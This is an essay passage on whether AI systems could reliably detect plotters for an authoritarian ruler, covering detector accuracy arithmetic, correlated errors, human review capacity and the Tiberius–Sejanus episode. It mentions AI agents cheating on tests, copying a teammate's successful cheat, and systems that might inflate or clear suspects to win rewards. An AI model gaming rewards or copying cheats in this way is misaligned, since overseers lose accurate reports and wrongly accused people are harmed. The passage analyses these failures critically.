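Advanced models may also understand what people want and stop chasing the literal score. Some do, for example Claude Opus 5.5, which reported a faulty test every time instead of cheating. An AI like that might tell a ruler that it had found no plots this month, even if its instructions rewarded finding them.

However, an AI that faithfully served the ruler's intentions would not reassure his ministers. If he wants above all to stay in power, it would have good reason to investigate them first. He may also want things he doesn't admit. Harari argues that authoritarian politics depends on double meanings, as when a constitution promises free speech and everyone knows not to use it. Officials learn through fear which statements to take seriously, but an AI might take the constitution literally. Or it might recognize that the official language is insincere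 and conclude, perhaps correctly, that the ruler wants a pretext to remove his rivals.

For this reply to work, the ruler would have to state his real priorities, including how many innocent people he was prepared to harm for a small reduction in risk. He would also have to accept unwelcome reports without punishing the people who ran the system, or they would soon adjust it to produce reports he liked.

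The ruler could instead buy several AI systems and compare their answers. If their mistakes were independent, a second detector that was also 95 per cent accurate would flag only about 7 or 8 of the 150 loyal officials flagged by the first, while still flagging 2.7 of the plotters on average. The chance that someone flagged by both was plotting would be 27 per cent, up from 1.9 per cent with one detector. A third such detector would raise it to 87 per cent.

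But the mistakes would probably not be independent. Systems that read the same phone records would tend to suspect the same people, and if they had learned from the same past convictions, they would repeat the same prejudices. The ruler would need suppliers with separate data and training. He would also have to stop the systems from influencing each other, since agents in Vaid's experiments copied a teammate's cheat once they saw it succeed. And he couldn't just reward whichever system found more enemies, or they might compete as the Soviet regional police chiefs did. Rewarding one system for proving another wrong would be better, though that system could then earn its reward by clearing guilty people.

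Human review is easier to arrange for the elite than for the public. If a team of five investigators needs a month for each case, 153 officials would occupy about 64 investigators for a year. The 10,000 false alarms in the example with a million citizens would occupy more than 4,000. Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that the bottleneck created by human review begins to eliminate the speed and scale that attracted the government to AI.

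Deciding whom to trust with the review is harder. The investigators would need access to the AI's evidence, enough expertise to understand it and the authority to overrule the AI. Harari argues that a body with all three would also be strong enough to limit the dictator. Its members would belong to the elite they were investigating, so they might protect their friends or be among the accused themselves. A ruler could keep the body weak, but then it would probably approve whatever the AI recommended.

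The Roman emperor Tiberius faced a version of this problem. In AD 26 he withdrew to Capri and left much of the business of Rome to Sejanus, the commander of his guard, who influenced what Tiberius heard and helped destroy several of the emperor's relatives. According to the historian Josephus, Tiberius's sister-in-law Antonia sent a trusted slave to Capri with a letter warning him that Sejanus was plotting against him. Tiberius had Sejanus executed in AD 31. A ruler whose AI screened all his messages might never receive such a letter. But even this second source did not completely settle whether Sejanus was planning a coup, and historians still disagree about it.
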